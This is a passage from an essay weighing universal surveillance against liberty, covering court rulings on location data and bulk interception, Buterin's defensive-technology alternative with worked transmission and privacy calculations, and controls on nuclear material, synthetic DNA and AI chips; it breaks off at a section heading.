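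An average hides how the losses are distributed. Suppose that 99 people in 100 didn't mind their tags at all, but that for the remaining one the tag destroyed a third of the value of life. The average loss would be 0.33 per cent, so the system would pass the test above even though it would severely harm 83 million people.

Waldron's question about distribution is in some ways easier to answer in the test case than in the debate over terrorism, because a pandemic threatens everybody and everybody would wear a tag. But the burden would still be unequal, since the same tag would be a nuisance to one person and a disaster for another, such as a gay man in a country that imprisons gay people. Bostrom's milder version, in which only people on a list of suspects would wear tags, would concentrate the burden much more.

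McCabe (2022), in *How does a country balance its national security with civil liberties*, adds that people's own exposure to a danger may affect how seriously they take it. He wonders how much his judgment reflects being more likely to be on a plane than walking through a high-crime Chicago neighbourhood. Zedner (2005), in *Securing liberty in the face of terror*, likewise asks what is on the scales, what tips them, and in whose interest. Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, rejects both the trade-off thesis and the image of scales.

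Security may also involve more than protection from violent death. In *Safety and Security*, Waldron (2021) criticises the "pure safety" conception of security and broadens it to include people's way of life. On that view, a tag that protected someone's body but left her afraid to meet her friends would increase her security in one way and reduce it in another.

None of this refutes Posner and Vermeule's point that a greater danger can justify greater restrictions. But it undermines their case that judges should defer to the executive, because judges are often in a better position to ask who bears the burden of keeping everyone else safe.

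### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit, a leading defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, thinks people can lose their freedom even if nobody interferes with them. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases, whether or not he ever does. A slave with a kind master may do what she likes, but she isn't free, because she depends on him staying kind.

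On Pettit's view, even Bostrom's compromise of a surveillance system left mostly switched off would make citizens less free from the day it was installed, if officials could turn it on whenever they liked. Most discussions instead treat the danger as the chance that somebody will later misuse the system. In 2013 the historian Quentin Skinner made much the same point as Pettit about email surveillance. He argued that people lose liberty when someone has the power to read their messages, even if nobody does.

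Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think the republican view gives too much weight to unused power. If it were practically certain that no official would switch on the cameras, it would be hard to name anything the power stopped citizens from doing. Citizens may have good reason to worry about the power, but only because officials might use it. The republican view can also seem to imply that people are unfree in every state with an army, since the state could turn the army on them.

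Pettit answers that power doesn't dominate people if they can effectively control how officials use it, through elections, courts and other ways to challenge decisions. The safeguards on a standby system would therefore have to bind even a government that wanted to break them. That would rule out a system protected only by the government's promises, or by a warrant rule that the government could repeal at will. It might allow one that needed the consent of several independent bodies, had public conditions for switching it on, and shut down automatically after a fixed time.

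A world in which any competent biologist could start the pandemic would involve domination too, because everyone would live at the mercy of strangers. This gives republicans a reason to want protection in the test case, provided that the public controls those who supply it. But nearly every country would have to take part, and many are dictatorships in which the public controls very little. Their citizens would lack the control Pettit requires, as would foreigners if a superpower forced the system on them.

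### How courts decide

Judges have had to turn these arguments into rules. American courts mostly ask whether a search is reasonable, while European courts ask whether an interference with privacy is necessary and proportionate.

In *Carpenter v. United States*, the police had obtained a robbery suspect's mobile phone location records without a warrant. According to SCOTUSblog's *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in June 2018 that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The majority was troubled that phone companies collected such records about everyone, which let the police trace the past movements of people nobody had suspected at the time. But as the legal news site JD Supra noted, the Court declined to extend the ruling to conventional tools such as security cameras, and it left room for searches without a warrant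 in emergencies.

The US Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia, police got a warrant that made Google supply data on all the phones within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. Google's service had logged each phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Officers narrowed the list in stages and received three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data did not count as a search, and that users had voluntarily shared the data with Google. The Court rejected both arguments. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that access to such a database gives the government a "virtual panopticon", even if officers look at only a few hours of it.

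The Court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid. A judge can normally issue one only if there is probable cause and the warrant describes the search specifically. Both requirements would be hard to meet with freedom tags. In the earlier example with 300 plotters, about nine in ten of the final suspects were guilty, but the system had to search everybody to find them.

American law does allow some searches of people who aren't suspected of anything, such as those at airports. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks set up to find drugs, but added that the police could almost certainly use a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. In the test case, the danger of a pandemic is the same every year rather than imminent, so an emergency exception that covered it would never end.

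Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. As the European Court of Human Rights' *Mass surveillance* (2024) explains, a state may interfere with private life only if the interference is lawful and "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as national security, public safety or health. The leading case is the Court's *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), which concerned British intelligence agencies' bulk interception of communications.

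*UK violated human rights by bulk intercepting regime* reports that the judges unanimously found a violation but did not prohibit bulk interception in general. According to *Mass surveillance* (2025), by the European Court of Human Rights and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, they divided interception into four stages: collecting messages, searching them with chosen terms, having analysts read the results, and storing or sharing what the analysts found. They considered it a fairly minor interference to collect messages and immediately discard some of them, but thought the interference became more serious at each stage. Their view partly agrees with Richard Posner's, though he saw no invasion of privacy until a human being looked.

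The judges wanted safeguards at every stage and found three serious gaps in the British system. No independent body authorised the interception. Warrant applications did not state the categories of search terms. And nobody inside the agencies had to approve a search term linked to a particular person before an analyst used it.

In *National Security as Exception*, Duroy and Scheinin (2026) think this approach gives up too much. They argue that the Strasbourg court has in effect stopped asking whether mass surveillance is proportionate, and now treats national security as an exception to the right to privacy rather than as a legitimate aim. A state could then comply by adding the right procedures to a system that no free society should have. This is a particular concern with freedom tags, because Bostrom's scenario already includes supervisors, redaction and other safeguards.

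The European Union's top court has been stricter. In 2020 it ruled that a state could not make communications companies hand over everyone's traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies, because this went beyond what was strictly necessary. But in another judgment the same day, it let states facing a genuine and serious threat to national security, whether present or foreseeable, order companies to retain such data for a limited time. A government might argue that a danger with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring each year is foreseeable, but it would have more trouble showing that a permanent system meets the time limit.

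A proportionality test usually has three parts. The measure must help achieve a legitimate aim, any less intrusive measure must be less effective, and the benefit must justify the harm to rights. The second part mattered in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case about Russia's demand for the means to decrypt Telegram messages. According to EU Reporter's *European Court of Human Rights bans weakening of secure end-to-end encryption*, the judges concluded that states have ways to monitor encrypted messages without weakening every user's protection.

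In the test case, the tags passed this second part by assumption, since no milder measure would do as well. A real government would have to prove, for example, that cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and checks on DNA orders could not together remove as much of the danger.

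## The decentralist reply: defence that does not require watching people

Buterin thinks milder measures, such as cleaner air and faster vaccines, could make watching everyone unnecessary. The police need to catch nearly every attacker only because each successful attack would do intolerable harm. If most attacks failed, or did far less damage, a society could survive the ones the police missed.

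In the harm formula, defence lowers s (the chance that an attempt succeeds) and L (the loss from each success) instead of raising d (the share intercepted). In the earlier example of 8,000 attempts a century, the police had to stop 99.99 per cent to limit successes to one. If vaccines and clean air prevented 99.9 per cent of the deaths from each attack, 1,000 attacks would do as much harm as one did before, and the police would have to stop 87.5 per cent. If nine in ten attempts also failed, the police wouldn't have to stop any. But the defences have to be very good, because if they prevented only 90 per cent of the deaths and every attempt still succeeded, the police would have to stop 99.875 per cent.

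### Why defence might protect freedom

Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023) partly in response to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for rapid technological progress. He agrees that technology has done enormous good, but he wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. He argues that places that are easy to defend can have freer governments. Mountains helped Switzerland stay independent while leaving much of its power to the cantons, whereas the open Eurasian steppe led to centralised, less free government. He expects places that are easy to attack to face either constant danger or a protector who takes power and never gives it up.

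Geography supports this only loosely, since Afghanistan is mountainous and the Netherlands is flat. The more useful part of the argument is that defence can remove a government's reason for restricting people. If computers are secure, investigators hunting for hackers have less reason to invade people's privacy. If doctors can get vaccines quickly, officials have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease.

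In *d/acc*, Buterin objects to freedom tags on the grounds that central authorities are often the source of risk, and he uses Covid as evidence. Several governments funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which he says may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Compulsory distancing and vaccination provoked a political backlash that he thinks could last for decades.

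Nobody has established where the virus came from, so the research may have had nothing to do with it. The WHO's mistake is better evidence, because it discouraged governments everywhere from using ventilation, a cheap defence. But none of this shows that independent laboratories would be safer, since a private laboratory could do the same dangerous research with fewer people checking it.

### The pandemic of 2042

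Buterin illustrates his alternative with a story set in 2042, when a new virus appears. Wastewater monitoring and social media analysis had given enough early warning to stop the last two potential pandemics. This time prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give a 60 per cent chance of at least 10,000 cases. A day after scientists sequence the virus, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it in a single breath or in 15 minutes of indoor air. Within weeks, any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from published instructions.

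Most people change nothing yet and rely on filters and ventilation. Someone with an immune condition uses an AI assistant on their own device to pick restaurants with safe air. Two months later the pandemic is over. About 60 per cent of people wore a mask when their tester beeped and stayed at home when they tested positive. Together with the clean air, this pushed the transmission rate below one.

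The transmission rate, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above one and shrinks if it is below. Buterin gives no starting value, so suppose it is 3, about the same as for the first strain of Covid. Suppose also that clean air cuts transmission by 40 per cent, and that masks and isolation cut what remains by 48 per cent. (The second figure would follow if 60 per cent of people took these precautions and each of them spread 80 per cent less infection.) Then

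R = 3 × 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.94

The margin is thin. The table shows R under other assumptions, and the number of new cases after two months if an outbreak starts with 1,000 and each round of infection takes five days. The figures leave out immunity, which would slow the larger outbreaks.

| Change to the example | R | New cases per round after two months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 450 |
| Half of people take precautions, not 60 per cent | 1.08 | 2,500 |
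| Clean air cuts transmission by 30 per cent, not 40 | 1.09 | 2,900 |
| No clean air | 1.56 | 210,000 |
| No masks or isolation | 1.8 | 1.2 million |
| R starts at 6 instead of 3 | 1.87 | 1.9 million |

Even in the first row, the pandemic would not be over in two months, because new cases would have fallen only by about half. R would have to be about 0.56 for new cases to fall from 1,000 to one in that time. A vaccine might provide the rest of the reduction if it arrived soon enough.

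Clean air would slow the spread of a virus, so fewer people would be infected before a vaccine arrived. In a month, new cases would multiply by 729 with an R of 3, but only by 34 with an R of 1.8. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin hopes that people around the world could have a targeted vaccine or another preventive treatment within a month of a pandemic starting. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid vaccine almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published in January 2020.

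Clean air could plausibly cut infections by 40 per cent in some buildings. In 2022 Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found that students in the roughly 300 with mechanical ventilation had about a 74 per cent lower risk of catching Covid. But the schools with mechanical ventilation may have differed in other ways, and people also infect one another at home, where few have it.

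### Sharing warnings without identifying people

The AI assistant in Buterin's story uses air readings from many thousands of people and devices. A database of those readings could reveal who was ill and where they had been. Buterin wants to prevent this with zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy.

A **zero-knowledge proof** lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind man that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. If she answers correctly all 20 times, he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know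 which ball is red.

Modern versions replace the repeated questions with a short mathematical proof that a computer can check. Buterin's example is a passport, which carries the issuing government's digital signature. Its owner could prove to a website that she is a citizen of a certain country without revealing which citizen she is. Similarly, someone testing the air could prove that a certified device had taken a reading in a certain district without revealing whose device it was. But the proof would not show that the reading reflected the district's air, because someone could tamper with the air around the sensor.

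**Differential privacy** limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. The usual method is to add random noise. Formally, changing one person's data may not multiply the probability of any result by more than

e^ε

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

In a simple version, each phone tosses a virtual coin before reporting whether its owner is infected. If it lands heads, the phone reports the truth. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and reports "infected" for heads and "healthy" for tails. An infected person's phone then reports "infected" 75 per cent of the time, and a healthy person's phone does so 25 per cent of the time. The ratio is three, so ε is about 1.1, and nobody can be sure what a single report means. Researchers can still estimate the total, because

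share infected = 2 × share reporting "infected" − 0.5

If 26.5 per cent of phones report "infected", about 3 per cent of people are infected.

Repeated reports weaken the protection. A sick person could be up to 59,000 times more likely than a healthy one to send a particular set of ten reports about the same infection. The noise also hides small outbreaks. With a million phones, the margin of error would be about 1,700 people, so health officials would miss the first hundred cases. An office that held everyone's true results could publish a far more accurate total with only a little noise, but people would have to trust the office. Adding up encrypted results avoids this, because nobody sees the individual ones. Wastewater testing is simpler still, because the sewer has already mixed everyone's samples.

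These methods suit an epidemic because officials need to know where the virus is but don't need to know who has it. They would not help the police find a plotter, because they are designed to make individuals hard to identify.

### Buterin's case for privacy

Buterin thinks privacy does more than make people comfortable about sharing data. His April 2025 essay "Why I support privacy" defends it, according to ForkLog's summary, as a condition of freedom, order and progress.

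The argument from freedom is that people who control information have power over others. According to BlockTempo, Buterin fears that AI will help companies charge each customer a different price, and predict and steer what people do. People would then have to keep calculating how their private actions might look in public. The argument from order uses the example of the secret ballot, where a voter who can't prove how she voted can't sell her vote, and nobody can punish her for it. The argument from progress is that medicine needs personal data, which people will refuse to share if they expect someone to misuse it.

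The Ethereum Foundation (2025), which supports the development of Ethereum, similarly defines privacy as the freedom to choose what to share, when, and with whom. By this definition, people can choose to share their air readings and keep their privacy, but a requirement to wear a tag would take it away.

Buterin also rejects the compromise of giving only the authorities access to private data. According to BlockTempo, he argues that private companies often hold the data, employees may sell it, hackers may steal it, and a new government may use it differently. He thinks it is safest not to collect it centrally at all. McDonald (2025) reports in *Web3 Devs Must Prioritise Privacy As Govt Can’t Be Trusted* that Buterin now considers it too optimistic to assume that governments mean well.

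These are good reasons not to weaken everyone's encryption. They count for less against a warrant to search one suspect's phone, because such a search creates no central store of data. They also leave open how much privacy would be worth giving up to prevent a pandemic that could kill a billion people. Buterin can avoid that choice only if the defences work.

Encryption alone wouldn't preserve privacy in Bostrom's scenario. Buterin had hoped for the future that the economist David Friedman predicted, in which governments watch the physical world more closely but cryptography keeps the online world private. Bostrom agrees that encryption and anonymity tools make the future of digital surveillance harder to predict, but a tag that films someone's screen makes her encryption useless. People who want private messages would therefore have to resist the cameras too.

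### Resilience and non-proliferation

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about AI. They compare two ways to limit its misuse: non-proliferation, which aims to keep powerful models in a few hands, and resilience, which prepares society to withstand misuse wherever it comes from.

They argue that non-proliferation will get harder to enforce as more people learn to build powerful models and costs fall. It also creates single points of failure, because a policy that relies on a few companies to keep their models safe stops working once one model leaks. Resilience spreads protection across many defences. Their example is phishing, in which criminals use deceptive emails to steal passwords. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the user is a salesman or a thief, but an email filter can check the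 sender and the links, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggested a way to combine the approaches in April 2025. She thinks permanent non-proliferation is unrealistic, but that there is usually a delay between when the first model with a dangerous ability appears and when many people can get one like it. She calls this delay an adaptation buffer and wants governments to use it to prepare. For example, they could improve the screening of DNA orders while only a few companies have a model that could help make a pathogen.

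The buffer may be too short for slower defences. Buterin guesses that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card could run models about as good as the best models from a year or less earlier. Software companies can fix a flaw within weeks, but builders would take much longer to ventilate a country's schools, offices and homes. If they upgraded 4 per cent of indoor space a year, they would need 20 years to reach 80 per cent.

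### Whether defence can keep up

Bostrom warns that attack may keep its advantage however far technology advances, which is a problem for this whole approach. If one bomb can destroy a city and no shield can stop it, more research won't help. Buterin partly concedes this, writing that defensive solutions "don't work in all domains" and that nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armour.

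His optimism rests partly on environmental history. London's smog killed thousands of people in 1952, but the city's air is far cleaner now. The ozone layer has been recovering for decades. He concludes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one solves, provided people make the effort. But in these cases people had years to notice the harm and correct it, whereas a pathogen that killed billions in its first year would leave no time to develop the next generation of technology.

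Defenders can prepare for an airborne disease before anyone knows which virus will cause it, because an air filter catches particles whatever virus they carry. Filters partly meet Bostrom's demand for general protection, since they work against a whole class of weapons, including ones nobody has thought of. But they don't protect against diseases that spread through food, insects or touch.

Some defences could also help attackers. Buterin wants medical facilities everywhere to be able to make vaccines from public instructions, and Balvi, a fund he supports, pays only for open-source work. Bostrom would rather leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, because widely available equipment lets more people make weapons. If local vaccine production cut L by 90 per cent but made ten times as many people capable of an attack, the expected harm would not change. Clean air and better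 masks don't have this drawback, so they are safer to start with.

Buterin thinks the best objection to his first essay came from people who expect powerful AI soon. They said his plans would be fine if humanity had 50 years, but AI might match people in three years and far surpass them in another three. He replied that governments might also need to slow dangerous AI. He suggested legal liability and, if that was not enough, an emergency limit on industrial computing hardware.

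Under Buterin's liability proposal, people harmed by an AI system could sue its users, and perhaps also the companies that built it or offered it as a service. More unusually, they could sue the owner of any equipment that an AI hacked while causing a catastrophe. This would give a laboratory a reason to secure its machines in advance. But no laboratory could pay damages for a billion deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to take precautions unless insurers or regulators also demanded them. Buterin admits that liability would not restrain armies, which he considers the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI. He describes both measures as ways to gain time for better defences.

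### Who would install the defences, and who would pay

Some defences protect people without any effort on their part. Clean air, like clean water, benefits everyone in the building. Masks and home tests work only if people use them, and in the example above the outbreak grows if fewer than about 56 per cent do. People might cooperate more when frightened, but counting on that is risky. In the winter of 2023–24, fewer than a quarter of American adults got the updated Covid vaccine.

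Passive defences therefore seem more reliable, but somebody has to install them. Buterin is inspired by the engineers who defeated cholera in the nineteenth century by cleaning up the water supply. In London, a public board built the sewers, which required taxes and a central plan but no surveillance of residents. A government could likewise set ventilation standards and inspect buildings without filming the people in them. Such defence is less decentralized than Buterin's name for his programme suggests, but it gives officials much less power over individuals than freedom tags would.

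Buterin recognises that markets will not pay for enough of this defence, because a company can't easily charge everyone who benefits from an open vaccine design or a neighbour's clean air. Balvi's money came from a large windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021. In January 2026 Buterin said he had set aside 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, for open and verifiable technology, including software, hardware and biotechnology. This could pay for valuable research, but it comes to about half a cent for each person in the world.

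He would rather not leave all the funding decisions to governments, and has promoted a method called quadratic funding. A central pot tops up private donations so that each project receives

(sum of the square roots of its donations)²

Under quadratic funding, a project gets $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one donor gives $100. The rule rewards broad support, but Buterin accepts the criticism that it favours popular projects and can leave obscure but essential ones with nothing. Ventilation standards could easily be one of these.

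The cost of defensive technology is a weaker objection if the alternative is the High-tech Panopticon. At Bostrom's illustrative price of $140 a person, monitoring a family of four would cost $560 a year, enough to buy a couple of good air purifiers every year.

### What if the defences fail?

Strong privacy tools could make a failure of defence worse, because they would also hide the people planning an attack. The forum post *Dangers of Ethereum Privacy (90 % slash)* warns that anonymous payments would enable arms smuggling and cyberattacks, and that governments could prosecute the developers.

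How much privacy tools would matter depends on how many plots the police already stop. Suppose the police stop half of all plots, and private messaging reduces that to a quarter. The number that get through rises by half, so defences that cut the harm from each one by a third would offset the increase. If the police had been stopping 99 plots in 100, privacy tools that let one more through would double the harm. The conflict is therefore most serious where interception has to be nearly perfect.

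The risk that encryption will hide an attacker's plans is less serious today. Najibullah Zazi's emails gave him away, and encryption might have hidden what they said. But the police could have found Aum Shinrikyo without reading anyone's messages, and an attacker who works alone and tells nobody has few messages to hide.

Buterin and four co-authors have tried to reduce the conflict for payments with Privacy Pools, a system in which people pay cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address, which hides the link between the two. When they withdraw, they can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that their money didn't come from any deposit on a list of known thefts, without revealing which deposit was theirs. In *Ethereum Privacy*, a discussion on a research forum, co-author Ameen Soleimani argues that regulators have a real problem in telling good money from bad. He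 wants developers to strengthen privacy only as fast as they develop tools for such proofs.

This works well against a thief laundering stolen money, because the theft has already happened and investigators can list the stolen money. It would do little to stop a first-time bioterrorist who spends his own salary, because that money wouldn't be on any list.

### The threats that defence could cover

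Defence is most promising against airborne pathogens of moderate contagiousness, which usually take weeks to spread and have to pass through air that people can clean. It could also do a lot against cyberattacks, because engineers can copy a repair to millions of machines. Modern browsers already isolate websites from the rest of a computer. Buterin points out that most cryptocurrency has gone unstolen for over a decade, although anyone who hacked the owners' wallets could take it anonymously. Even so, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

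A pathogen that spread as easily as measles would be much harder to contain, because with a starting R of 15, defences would have to prevent more than 93 per cent of transmission. Masks and home isolation would fail against a pathogen that spread for months before making anyone ill, unless wastewater tests or something similar detected it first.

Defence can reduce some of the losses from a nuclear attack, but not the explosion itself. Buterin thinks that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, so local food and power could save many people who survived the blasts. They would not save the cities destroyed in the "easy nukes" scenario. Missile defences could make a Type-2a vulnerability worse, because a state that trusted its defences might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences by treaty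 in 1972 partly for this reason.

Defence would therefore shrink the already narrow group of technologies for which universal surveillance might be the only protection. It would help most in biology and least against bombs that anyone could build.

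## Controlling materials and computing power instead of people

No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear explosion, even though no air filter or vaccine can protect a city from one. Governments guard plutonium and highly enriched uranium, so they don't need to know what everyone is doing at home. These materials are a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or a small group of suppliers that a dangerous activity depends on.

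A chokepoint lowers N in the harm formula. In the earlier example, when N fell from 80 million people to 10,000, no more than one attack a century would succeed even if the police stopped none. If a chokepoint did this, the government would have to watch the ingredient and the 10,000 people with access to it, but not the other eight billion.

This assumes that people with access are no more willing to attack than anyone else. If ten plotters got jobs that gave them access, they would make 1,000 attempts in a century. But a government can vet 10,000 people far more thoroughly than 80 million.

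### When a chokepoint works

For controls on an input to work, attackers must need it and find it hard to replace. It must also be scarce enough that most people have no reason to own it, and conspicuous enough that inspectors can find it. Only a few suppliers should be able to provide it, because each additional one might be careless or dishonest.

The American campaign against methamphetamine shows how producers can get around controls on a replaceable input. In 2006 shops had to move cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter and record who bought them. Home laboratories became much rarer for a while, but large Mexican producers switched to a different starting chemical and soon made up the supply. The control worked better against amateurs than against organisations with chemists and money.

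### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons, much as an auditor checks a company's accounts. Each plant records what it holds, receives and ships, and the government reports the figures. Inspectors then count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take samples and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

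If a plant started with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 120, shipped 100 and ended with 517, three kilograms would be unaccounted for. Some of that might be stuck in the pipes, or the instruments might be slightly wrong. Inspectors also put seals on containers and point cameras at storage areas to find out whether anyone has moved material between visits.

The IAEA's benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, allowing for losses during manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) lists the current values.

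| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Smaller amounts than these could make a bomb. The US Energy Department uses four kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between inspections, so adopting the American figure would mean inspecting about twice as often. Moore calls any such change politically charged, because the agency is chronically short of money.

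Speed matters as well as quantity. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA assumes that a cheating state has already built and tested everything except the nuclear parts. Inspectors should therefore detect a diversion in about the time it takes to turn the material into those parts. The IAEA estimates that this takes seven to ten days for plutonium metal, but it usually aims to detect a diversion within a month.

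Accounting is also less precise in large plants. If a plant processed eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements could be off by 1 per cent, the error could hide 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The agency's reach is also uneven. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency checks only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the non-proliferation treaty. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009. Before 1991, Iraq secretly worked on enrichment while inspectors checked the material it had declared.

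All these failures involved governments, which can build their own enrichment plants. Individuals can't, so controlling materials works much better against them, and they are the main concern of Bostrom's argument.

### Synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to a sequence the customer sends. A company can screen orders by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and by checking who the customer is and whether she has a legitimate use for the DNA. DNA synthesis is a weaker chokepoint than plutonium because there are more suppliers and laboratories can buy benchtop machines to make DNA themselves.

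The US government first recommended screening in 2010, as a voluntary practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). It made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024, but President Trump ordered a replacement policy in May 2025. The White House issued that policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Newly sold benchtop machines must run only jobs authorised by an approved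 screening program, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

A DNA company that sells only to private customers doesn't have to screen anybody, and may be able to undercut competitors that do. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to make every supplier screen, and both chambers have bills that would require screening. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for compulsory screening, as did leaders of American DNA companies.

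Biosecurity researchers have pointed out other gaps, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that someone could avoid screening by ordering short fragments from several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, though it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. She adds that scientists can modify existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch, so synthesis isn't always necessary.

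The software also needs upkeep. In October 2025, researchers reported that some AI-redesigned sequences had evaded it in computer tests, though companies had already issued fixes, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

Other countries are moving in the same direction. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve it before it becomes law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell in the American market.

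### How much would partial coverage help?

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 90 per cent of the suppliers that screen could recognise such sequences, a plotter who picked a supplier at random would face about a 72 per cent chance of detection. If he had to order from three, his chance of getting past all of them would be about 2 per cent.

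But he wouldn't pick at random if he knew which companies didn't screen. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This is hard to reconcile with public accountability, because journalists and customers would also like to know which companies are careless.

The benefit of screening depends on how many people are able and willing to release a pandemic virus. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a leaflet from a group campaigning for compulsory screening, says that about 100,000 people can now engineer pandemic viruses. If one in a million of them were willing and tried once a year, there would be about ten attempts in a century. Screening that stopped 72 per cent would leave about three. That is a large improvement, but three releases could still be disastrous if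 each could kill a billion people.

### AI chips

Training an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power ("compute"). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to control, for four reasons.

Large AI computers are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and needs an industrial building. Compute is also excludable, because two people can't use the same chip's capacity at once and its owner can cut off a user, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, since regulators can count chips and measure their speed, but nobody has a good way to measure a researcher's talent. Finally, few companies can supply it. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that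 only ASML in the Netherlands produces.

Controls on AI chips for data centres would leave nearly everyone alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 these chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 chips of all kinds.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, however. Inspectors need information from the operator to learn that, and sharing it could expose trade secrets or customers' private data. Some dangerous models may also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth as much compute to train as GPT-4. A 2023 American executive order therefore required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if they used more than 10²³ operations, while the threshold for most other models was 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

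### Export controls and location checks

The United States barred the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It has since changed its policy several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, licences for the H200, one of Nvidia's stronger chips.

Smugglers also get around the rules. The think tank CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even at the high estimate, the controls are still useful because smuggling raises prices and makes large clusters harder to assemble, whereas plutonium controls would fail if smugglers moved even one bomb's worth.

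Location verification could make smuggling harder. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip answers with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light,

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A chip in Beijing would need at least 30 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away. If the response comes back in two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but to make it seem closer he would have to extract its key and put it in another device near the server.

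The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location verification software that customers could choose to install. A voluntary check mainly helps honest customers show that they are honest. A compulsory check would track equipment instead of people, though a government could still learn a lot about a company from the location of its chips.

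### Buterin's weekly signatures

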